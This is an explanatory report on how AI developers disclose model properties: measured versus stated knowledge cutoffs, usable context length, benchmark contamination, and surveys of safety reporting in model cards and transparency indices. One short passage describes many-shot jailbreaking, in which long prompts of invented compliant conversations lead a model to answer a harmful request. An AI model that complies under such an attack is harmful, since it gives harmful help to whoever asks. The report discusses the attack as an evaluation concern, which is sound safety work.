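Their measure was perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For a text of N tokens, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, it is

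perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives each a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Text that a model saw in training, especially many times, tends to have low perplexity. If the May 2019 version of a Wikipedia article has the lowest perplexity of any version, the model probably learned from something close to that version.

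Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of values in each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The result became less consistent only when they used as few as about 50 articles. They also collected 500 New York Times articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020, to represent sources that grow without changing their old pages.

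The method gave the correct cutoff for models trained on the Pile, an open collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. Models trained on newer collections had effective cutoffs much earlier than the dates of their newest data. RedPajamas included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model trained on it best matched Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019. FalconRW, whose web data ran to February 2023, had its lowest perplexity around January 2020.

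These training sets are public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. They indexed nearly four trillion tokens, searched for passages that resembled the Wikipedia articles, and matched each passage to the most similar monthly version. In the RedPajamas data, over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

Much of that old text came from new web crawls. A crawler that runs in 2023 collects whatever is online that year, including copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years earlier and never updated. A developer who adds recent crawls to make a model more current therefore also adds a lot of outdated text.

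Developers try to remove repeated text (deduplication), but many copies get through. C4, a dataset from a 2019 crawl, was filtered to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but Cheng and colleagues found two documents in it with the same passage, differing only in blank spaces. FalconRW excludes Wikipedia's own site but contains copies of its articles from other sites.

Better deduplication would not necessarily help. The Pile includes the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design. When Cheng and colleagues examined a version of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp minimum in March 2020 was gone and the effective cutoff was earlier. Deduplication had removed the extra recent copies, so the older copies from the web had more influence.

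A model that best matches Wikipedia from 2019 can still answer questions about events in 2022, because perplexity on thousands of articles mostly reflects wording that rarely changes. But if the training data has eight pages with last year's tax rate and one with this year's, the model may well give last year's. Perplexity on the New York Times articles, which don't have a stream of older versions, rose in early 2020, just when the models' web data ended. A stated cutoff is therefore a better guide to whether a model has information about an event than to whether it will give the latest version of a fact that changes.

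The models in this study are small and old by current standards. Developers have had more than two years to improve their filtering, and Anthropic says it deduplicated and filtered the data for Opus 5. But outsiders can't count the old copies in a private dataset, and the perplexity test needs token probabilities that most developers of closed models don't provide.

### Testing closed models with news questions

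In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models about the news, a method that also works on closed models. They were worried about models that use outdated facts without warning. In one test, they asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model applied older, less protective American thresholds. Its answer did not mention that 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff, or that its information might be out of date.

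To build the benchmark, Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model turn them into about 8,400 candidate questions. They then checked the candidates by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. They wanted questions whose answers nobody could have known in advance, such as the date of an actor's unexpected death, so they threw out questions about scheduled events, such as the date of a public holiday.

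Each model received the same instructions to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. A second language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the correct one. On 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human graders. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.81 with one grader and 0.83 with the other.

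The scores then form a long series in order of date, and the task is to find where they drop. Individual scores are noisy, so Pęzik and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time. It divides the series into segments and minimizes

(sum of the costs of the segments) + β × (number of changepoints),

where a changepoint is a boundary between segments and β is a penalty for adding one. A common choice of cost is the sum of squared distances from the segment's average. Without the penalty, the algorithm would keep cutting until every segment was perfectly uniform.

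For example, the scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 have an average of 1. Six of them are one point away from it and the other two equal it, so the total squared error is 6. If the algorithm cuts the series in the middle, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25, and each half has a squared error of 0.75, for a total of 1.5. The cut reduces the error by 4.5, so it is worth making if β is below 4.5. With β = 2, the objective falls from 6 to 3.5. If β were below 0.375, however, the algorithm would also separate the lone 1 in each half, which may only reflect a lucky guess or a hard question. The number of boundaries that PELT finds therefore depends on β, and Pęzik and colleagues don't report the value they used.

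The table shows seven of their results. The second column gives the developer's stated cutoff as they recorded it, and the third gives the model's answer when they asked for its cutoff.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024; January 2025 |
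| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023; December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024; June 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023; May 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023; September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

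Grok-4 is the simplest case. It averaged about 1.7 points out of 2 on events from the start of 2021 to late 2024, and its score then dropped sharply at about the cutoff date that xAI states.

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. The last drop is within weeks of Anthropic's reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025, which supports that date as an endpoint. But users can't tell from the date that the model did noticeably worse on events from the preceding 22 months than on earlier ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added more selective updates.

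That explanation looks doubtful given their other results. At least eleven models from nine developers, including Amazon, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, had a drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a first round of training at the same time. A shared source of data may have shrunk at that point, or the questions may have become harder. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o and Grok-4 show no such drop. The pattern is too common to reveal much about how Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.

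GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, has the largest gap in the table between the stated cutoff and the last measured drop. Its average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. Pęzik and colleagues give OpenAI's stated date as July 2024, but OpenAI's model card gives June 2024, so the gap is nine or ten months. OpenAI's date could be literally correct if the training data for those last months contained little news, but it would mislead anyone who used the model to answer questions about current affairs.

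The benchmark has some known errors. A model has an even chance of guessing the winner of a tennis match. The automatic grader could also accept as plausible a model's answer that the boxer George Foreman was still alive in 2025, although he died that March. These errors add noise but don't move the boundary much. The choice of sources matters more. All the questions come from eleven British and American news outlets, with about a third from the *Independent*. A model's knowledge of medicine, software or Polish politics may end at a different time. Pęzik and colleagues plan a Polish version of the benchmark to test the last of these.

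Their published results cover models released up to August 2025. The October 2025 question set could not locate a cutoff in 2026 because its questions end before then, so checking the current models would require newer questions. The older results show that the accuracy of one developer's stated dates can vary, since OpenAI's date was accurate for GPT-4o but far off for GPT-OSS.

### Whether the model lacks the data or has learned to refuse

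A drop in scores can mean that the data is missing or that the model is declining to answer. Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" about anything after a certain date, even when its training data covers the event, and the instructions in LLMLagBench also invite models to decline. Pęzik and colleagues therefore counted refusals separately, which helps to distinguish the two explanations.

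In February 2023, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 28.7 to 46.8 per cent and its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93. If a refusal scores 0, dividing each average by the share of questions answered gives the average for answered questions alone. That was about 1.75 both before and after (1.25 ÷ 0.713 and 0.93 ÷ 0.532), so the whole drop came from answering less often. The model may have learned to be more cautious about recent events, or it may have had less knowledge of them and been good at recognizing what it didn't know.

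GPT-OSS-120B's refusals rose only from 5.9 to 32.2 per cent, while its average score on the questions it answered fell from about 0.77 to 0.28. It still answered most questions and was usually wrong, which is strong evidence that it lacked the knowledge. This behaviour is also worse for users, who get a wrong answer where Sonnet 4 would have declined.

Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99 per cent of questions about events after June 2024, seven months before Google's stated cutoff. The benchmark can't show whether Google overstated how recent the data was or trained the model to be very cautious about the last few months of its training data. To find out, a tester would need questions that make refusal harder, such as multiple-choice questions with four options, which a model with no knowledge should get right about a quarter of the time.

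One comparison suggests that a model's refusals sometimes conceal very little knowledge. A Mistral model refused nearly every question about 2025 and got all 15 it attempted wrong. PLLuM, a version of the same model with further training, guessed much more often. It earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9 per cent) about events after its cutoff, which Pęzik and colleagues attribute to guesses and grading errors. Both models had a clear drop in scores.

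### Asking a model for its own cutoff

The easiest test is to ask the model, but the answer is often wrong. Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, about two years before its measured drop. Of the models Pęzik and colleagues tested whose developers state a cutoff, none gave a later date than the developer's, and many gave a much earlier one.

A model can't inspect its training data, so it can only repeat a date from text it has learned or from its instructions. Most text about AI models on the web concerns older models. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, which ran the original ChatGPT. By the time OpenAI built GPT-OSS, the web contained many ChatGPT replies, and the model may have learned from them that an assistant gives this date. Pęzik and colleagues propose that the cause is either very cautious training or poor self-assessment.

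A model's answer that matches the developer's stated cutoff doesn't confirm the date, since the developer may have trained the model to give it. Llama 3.1 70B gave December 2023, the same date Meta gives, but its scores dropped in September.

Instructions can also make a model's training data seem more recent than it is. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced part of the instructions that Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5. In that part, Anthropic states that it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, and that Claude knows about these events only from the notice. A tester who asked Opus 5 about the suspension could get a correct answer and wrongly conclude that its training data ran into July. Using the API without such instructions and with web search off is a better way to test what a model learned in training.

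### Why the date matters for test results

A model may have memorized a test's answers if they were online when the developer collected its training data. Researchers call this contamination. To avoid it, developers often choose tests that are newer than the model's knowledge cutoff.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 on ArXivMath, a benchmark that draws new problems every month from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. To avoid contamination, it used the 49 problems from June 2026, and the model scored 90.8 per cent without tools. The card's stated cutoff suggests that the training data ended in May, but Anthropic collected some data until July. Since the benchmark's answers come from paper abstracts, a single crawled page could reveal one. There is no sign that this happened, but the stated cutoff alone doesn't rule it out.

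The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad gives better evidence. It took place on 15 and 16 July, about a week before the launch, which left very little time for the problems to enter the training data. Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each of the six problems, and a panel of three language models judged all 24 correct. Human experts checked one solution per problem and gave each full marks.

Developers can also avoid relying on dates. RiemannBench keeps its 25 mathematics problems private, and DeepSWE uses 113 programming tasks written from scratch. Pęzik and colleagues also withhold their news questions to prevent contamination. A test loses this protection if it becomes public. Its risk of contamination then probably grows with age, because other sites copy it and the copies survive deduplication, as the old Wikipedia articles did.

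Web search creates a different problem, because a model can look up answers published after its training ended. Anthropic let Opus 5 search the web during Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, but blocked websites known to discuss the test. Another Claude model then read the transcripts for signs that Opus 5 had found the test's answers online, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong.

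Readers therefore need the latest date on which any data entered the training set to judge contamination, but the earlier date at which good coverage ends to judge whether an answer is current. OpenAI's test of GPT-6.2 on browser flaws from June to August 2026 depends on the latest date. If OpenAI collected some data after its stated cutoffs, the flaws from August would be safer evidence of skill than those from early June.

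Contamination can affect safety tests too. A model that was trained on a public list of harmful requests, along with good refusals, may do well on that list and still fail when someone words a request differently.

### Advertised and usable context

The size of the context window doesn't show how well a model uses the text it accepts. Websites that compare models tend to repeat the developer's figure. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, for example, lists a window of a million tokens alongside the site's own measurements of the model's intelligence and speed.

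A simple way to test a context limit is to hide one sentence in a long irrelevant text and ask the model to find it. Most long-context models became very good at this, but the task is unusually easy because the question tells the model what to look for. In *RULER* (2024), Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia added harder tasks, such as finding several hidden items, following a chain of variables that refer to one another, and identifying the most common words in the whole text. They defined a model's usable length as the longest input on which it still scored higher than an older model, Llama 2 7B, did on inputs of about 4,000 tokens. They tested 17 models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and only about half met that standard at 32,000.

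Those models are obsolete, and current context windows are about thirty times as long. Accepting a text is still different from using it, but the 2024 scores don't measure how large that gap is in current models.

The long-context section of Anthropic's card for Opus 5 contains one benchmark, ProgramBench. The model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way, without using the internet or a decompiler. The programs range from small command-line tools to large systems such as the database SQLite. Anthropic removed 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs did badly on the hidden tests, which suggested that the tests were unreliable.

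Opus 5 worked on each remaining task in five episodes. Each episode started with an empty context and the code from the previous one, and had a budget of up to a million tokens. Opus 5 passed 83 per cent of the hidden tests after the first episode and 93 per cent after the fifth. Opus 4.8 went from 80 to 90 per cent, and Mythos 5 from 84 to 93.

Anthropic considers this a strong measure of long-context coding because the episodes varied in length up to the full window and the work resembles what customers do. It is more realistic than searching for a hidden sentence. But the reported scores combine short and long episodes, so they don't show whether the model gets worse after, say, 600,000 tokens. The improvement over five episodes shows that Opus 5 can continue a project from saved files, which is useful but partly removes the need for a long context.

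In BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic gave Opus 5 up to ten million tokens per task, ten times the advertised context window. It used compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of the work with a shorter version. Because compaction began at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the window, the BrowseComp score is not evidence that the model can handle a million tokens at once. Anthropic may have chosen this point for cost or speed, since every further step has to process the accumulated text again, or because the model searched better with a shorter context.

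The most useful disclosure would be the model's scores on the same questions as the input grows from 10,000 tokens to the full window. Such tests are expensive for outsiders. At Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, a thousand separate prompts that fill the window would cost about $8,000 for input alone, though reusing the same long text would reduce the cost.

### The length of safety tests

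Long inputs can weaken safeguards as well as accuracy. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues filled prompts with invented conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a real request at the end. The attack became more effective as the number of examples grew, and a larger context window fits more of them. A model that refuses a harmful request on its own may therefore comply when the request follows 100,000 words of examples.

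The contents list of Anthropic's Opus 5 card has a section on long context in the capabilities chapter but none in the chapters on safeguards, agents or alignment. The card divides its tests of harmful requests into single requests and conversations with several turns. A conversation with many turns can still be short, since ten exchanges of 300 words each come to about 5,400 tokens at the rate Anthropic gives for its newer tokenizer, or roughly 0.5% of a million-token window.

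Tests of agents probably use longer inputs, because an agent's context fills with web pages, code and the results of earlier steps. Some tests may come close to the limit. But unless the developer reports input lengths, a customer who loads 800,000 tokens of company documents before asking a question can't tell whether the published refusal rates apply.

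## Counting what is disclosed across many releases

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which wrote most of the reports described so far, disclose more than most developers. To find out how common such reports are, researchers have recorded what developers published with hundreds of releases. They found a safety result for 3.6 per cent of the models in one sample and safety content in 75 per cent of the model cards in another. The figures differ mainly because the researchers chose different models and counted different things as disclosure.

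### The share of models with a safety result

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. The Indian Express reported the findings in October.

SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, from tests of harmful output, jailbreak resistance, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general claims that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety.

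| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety result for the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| The same, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither a qualifying result nor "no disclosure" | 13 | 1.5% |

The last row is the 13 models left after subtraction, and The Indian Express doesn't explain it. Under the coding rule, saying that a model was tested without giving a result doesn't count as disclosure, so SemiAnalysis may have put such models in a separate category. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the share to only 5.1 per cent.

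The number of models in the sample has a much larger effect. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, well over one a month, so most of the 857 models can't have been top models. Developers often release a model in several sizes and then add versions for programming or images. If a company publishes test results for only the largest of six models in a family, the disclosure rate is one in six under SemiAnalysis's rule, but it would be 100% if families were counted instead.

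If only a tenth of the 857 were top models and all 31 results belonged to them, about 36 per cent of top models would have a published result, ten times the headline figure but still a minority. The early years also lower the share, since system cards for large language models only began to appear in about 2023. Counting only each company's best model, year by year, would give a better picture of current practice.

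SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding doesn't depend on the denominator used.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The Chinese figure of 3.6 per cent cannot fairly be compared with OpenAI's or Anthropic's record on their flagship models, because it includes every small variant. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, made a fairer comparison. It recorded which dangerous-capability and misalignment tests eight developers had each reported for one flagship model.

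| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Automated AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned, no details | Yes | No | No |
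| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | No | No | No | No |

The gap between American and Chinese developers is therefore real, at least for these eight models, and doesn't come from counting small variants. But a "yes" can cover different amounts of testing. Anthropic's biology tests for Sonnet 4.5 did not include chemical risks, while Google tested chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

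Comparisons of single models also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence collected up to 8 November. By the time it came out in December, four of the eight developers had newer models that it did not cover: Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

A "no" in the table means that the institute found no report of a test, though the developer may still have run one. For example, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, assessed models in 2025 and has invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026. Participating companies may have results that never appear in a public document about their models. Customers can't use such results, but their existence would matter to anyone asking whether Chinese developers test their models.

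Other samples make disclosure look better than it is. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents safety reports as trading cards, covers 28 models from nine developers, and 16 of those models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the site starts from published reports, it is useful for comparing them but can't show how many models lack one. Free Systems also had to decide what counts as one release. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a system card but have separate entries. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also share a card, but only Fable 5 has an entry.

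### What model cards mention

A much larger group of developers publishes models on Hugging Face. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 models with the most downloads on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 (75.2 per cent) had fields about safety.

Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords to see which risks were covered. Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 256, and words about harmful bias in 183. A keyword match shows only that a card mentions a subject. Many safety sections warned that the model might generate harmful content but did not say how the developer had tested it, what had gone wrong or what kind of attack had caused the failure.

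A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of keywords in its card. The developer was a better predictor, with many keywords in cards from Meta and Google and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Because Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, Alibaba's habits had a large effect on the totals.

For their AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues sorted the contents of 100 Hugging Face model cards into 11 categories and marked each category as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance measures. About 65 per cent covered safety evaluation, about 60 per cent covered bias and fairness, and about 60 per cent listed unsuitable uses.

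Mamirov and colleagues write that safety-critical categories often fall below 50 per cent, but interpretability, at about 20 per cent, is the only one that does among the shares they give. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model works internally, and a developer can test a model's behavior thoroughly without it. Their stronger finding is that the cards often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in detail. This agrees with what Chae and colleagues found in a different and larger sample.

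### Turning documents into a score

Mamirov and colleagues also built software that scores a model's documentation out of 100. Safety evaluation is worth 25 points, and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, are worth 20. The model's basic details and its training data are worth 15 each. Intended use is worth 10, and the remaining 15 points cover inputs and outputs, hardware and energy use, and risk mitigations.

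The software scores each subject within these sections separately. For jailbreaks, which are worth four points, it searches the web for the developer's documents and gives what it finds to three language models. Each model labels the information as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the software uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, so researchers could repeat the scoring whenever a developer updates its documents.

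xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, and most other developers scored below 60. The 50 models together lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Each of these subjects is worth four points, so the most that 50 models could lose on any one of them is 200. The models therefore missed 74 per cent of the available points for deception, 62 per cent for hallucinations and 58 per cent for child safety.

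These scores depend on debatable weights. A developer could say nothing about safety evaluation or critical risks and still earn 55 points. Disclosing red-teaming results earns one point, while disclosing the token count earns two. Mamirov and colleagues don't say how many points a mere mention earns, and they don't compare the language models' labels with those of human readers. They refer to 23 subjects in the text but list 36 in the scoring table. If the web search misses a document, the software treats the information in it as absent, which is a serious risk when developers spread results over several documents.

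### Transparency as a company trait

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on a wider range of disclosures. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build products on, so the category includes frontier models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition.

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | Highest score | Source of the information |
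| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers collected information on the other six |

Because the method changed each time, the rise and later fall in average scores may not reflect similar changes in transparency. In 2024 companies could earn points by disclosing new information in their reports. They did so on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators and added some on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. They also scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

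Changes for individual companies are better evidence than the average. From 2024 to 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. New indicators could explain a general fall, but they don't easily explain why Meta lost so much more than Amazon. Mistral may have lost points partly because it submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, had the clearest drop in disclosure. It disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. This comparison doesn't depend on how anyone scores the answers.

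Most of the index has little to do with safety tests. It has 34 indicators on the data, labor and computing power that go into a model, and others on how people use it. IBM scored 95, partly because it disclosed six things that no other company did. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so contamination is hard to rule out from public documents.

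This difference in coverage probably explains why xAI scored 14 in the Transparency Index, tied for last place, and about 80 per cent in the Atlas in the same month. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 mostly covers refusals, dangerous uses and resistance to attacks, which earn a lot of points in the Atlas. The Transparency Index gives more weight to how xAI built the model and what happens after release.

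The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies on their conduct as well as their disclosures. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas. The institute collected the evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Two of the six areas are most relevant to safety reports.

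| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

For risk assessment, the reviewers considered tests of dangerous capabilities, how hard the company tried to draw them out, and trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. They also considered independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. OpenAI ranked first, partly because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Mistral received an F, so weak reporting isn't confined to Chinese companies.

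The information-sharing grade is harder to interpret. Its ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company could lose marks without withholding any test results. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute publishes only the average grades. The grades are useful as expert opinion on a company, but a customer can't use them to judge whether the report on a particular model is complete.

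### What a useful report of a test contains

Developers can report a test without telling readers much about it. In its July 2025 comparison sheet, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the Future of Life Institute rated the detail of reports on biological and chemical tests as high for Claude Opus 4 and moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These ratings show which reports are more detailed, but not what the less detailed ones leave out.

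*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more precise standard, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist doesn't cover red-teaming or trials in which people attempt a task with a model's help.

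| Part of the checklist | What the developer should report |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test bears on, the scores that would rule it in or out, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, the grading method, and checks on the graders |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
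| Performance | Typical or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | The scores of human experts and who they were, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, expected future scores, the time allowed for analysis, and any disagreements |

STREAM measures how well developers report a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could score well by describing a poor test in full. The description still helps, because outside experts need it to see that the test is poor.

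*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors had helped to write STREAM. For most tests, two of them separately judged each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and then all three settled the disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

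One of OpenAI's results shows why the details matter. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its older model o1. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at this kind of work.

OpenAI stated the answer format, as STREAM asks: the model had to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format that requires the model to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier version had probably become too easy to distinguish the two models. OpenAI couldn't have known about SecureBio's unpublished recommendation, but it could have warned that the easier format might hide a difference. It gave a clear explanation of this kind for another test, which it had changed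 from multiple choice to open questions.

OpenAI's report met STREAM's criterion for a human comparison on the virology test. It lacked labelled confidence intervals, so readers couldn't tell how far the two scores of 59 per cent might differ by chance. It also lacked an example question, which would have helped readers judge how closely the test resembles real laboratory work.

The other reports had different gaps. Google gave confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro but compared it only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison is inexact because the experts had taken the harder version of the test, but the human scores still change the impression given by Google's figures alone. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons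 without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 of the 28 apply to any one test. Of those 23, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing elicitation and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

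Individual tests scored lower than the combined total suggests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues deliberately chose three reports that were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so the average report at the time was probably worse. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. The three reports are too old to show how the cards of November 2026 would score.

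Developers also have reasons to leave some information out of reports on biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, divides this information into three levels in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Under this scheme, the main findings, results on public benchmarks and a study's limitations can be public. Fully specified threats and detailed test methods should be shared only within trusted networks, and a model's specific vulnerabilities should stay private.

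STREAM asks developers to publish more, including detailed elicitation methods. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details are too sensitive to publish, but they want the developer to show those details to an independent organisation and include its statement in the report. Reed and colleagues gave credit for such statements. Without one, readers can't tell whether a developer left out a detail for security reasons or because it would have weakened the result.

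### Common formats for test results

Even a well-reported result is hard to use if readers have to search a 200-page document for it. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short summary sheet. The sheet lists the modalities and languages the developer tested, and gives each score with its benchmark, scoring method and prompting method. Separate sections cover safety tests and assessments by outsiders, and readers should have a clear way to challenge a claim.

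Dhar and colleagues filled in the sheet for several models. For a small version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they found nine capability results and one safety score, 80.6, but no scoring method for the safety test and no outside risk assessment. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, they found 11 capability results and nothing on safety. The standard form makes these gaps obvious, but it marks them all "N.A.", which could mean that nobody ran the test, nobody published the result, or the test didn't apply.

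Despite its similar name, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, combining existing databases into a website with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each result, the website shows who reported the score, whether outsiders have the settings they need to repeat the test, and whether other reported scores are comparable. It also shows how well each benchmark is documented, but gives no overall grades.

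The website traces each score to a specific part of a benchmark. This matters because developers and websites may use the same name for several tests. Someone who looks up GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", for example, can see that it is an accuracy score on a version called MATH-500.

About 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum output length was missing for 95.6 per cent, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, was missing for 93.9 per cent. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider tested the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders reported 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

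These figures may understate how much developers disclose. Reuel and colleagues took some results from leaderboards, which may omit settings that the developer originally reported. Temperature is also a poor requirement for models such as Fable 5.2, because programmers should leave that setting out when using them.

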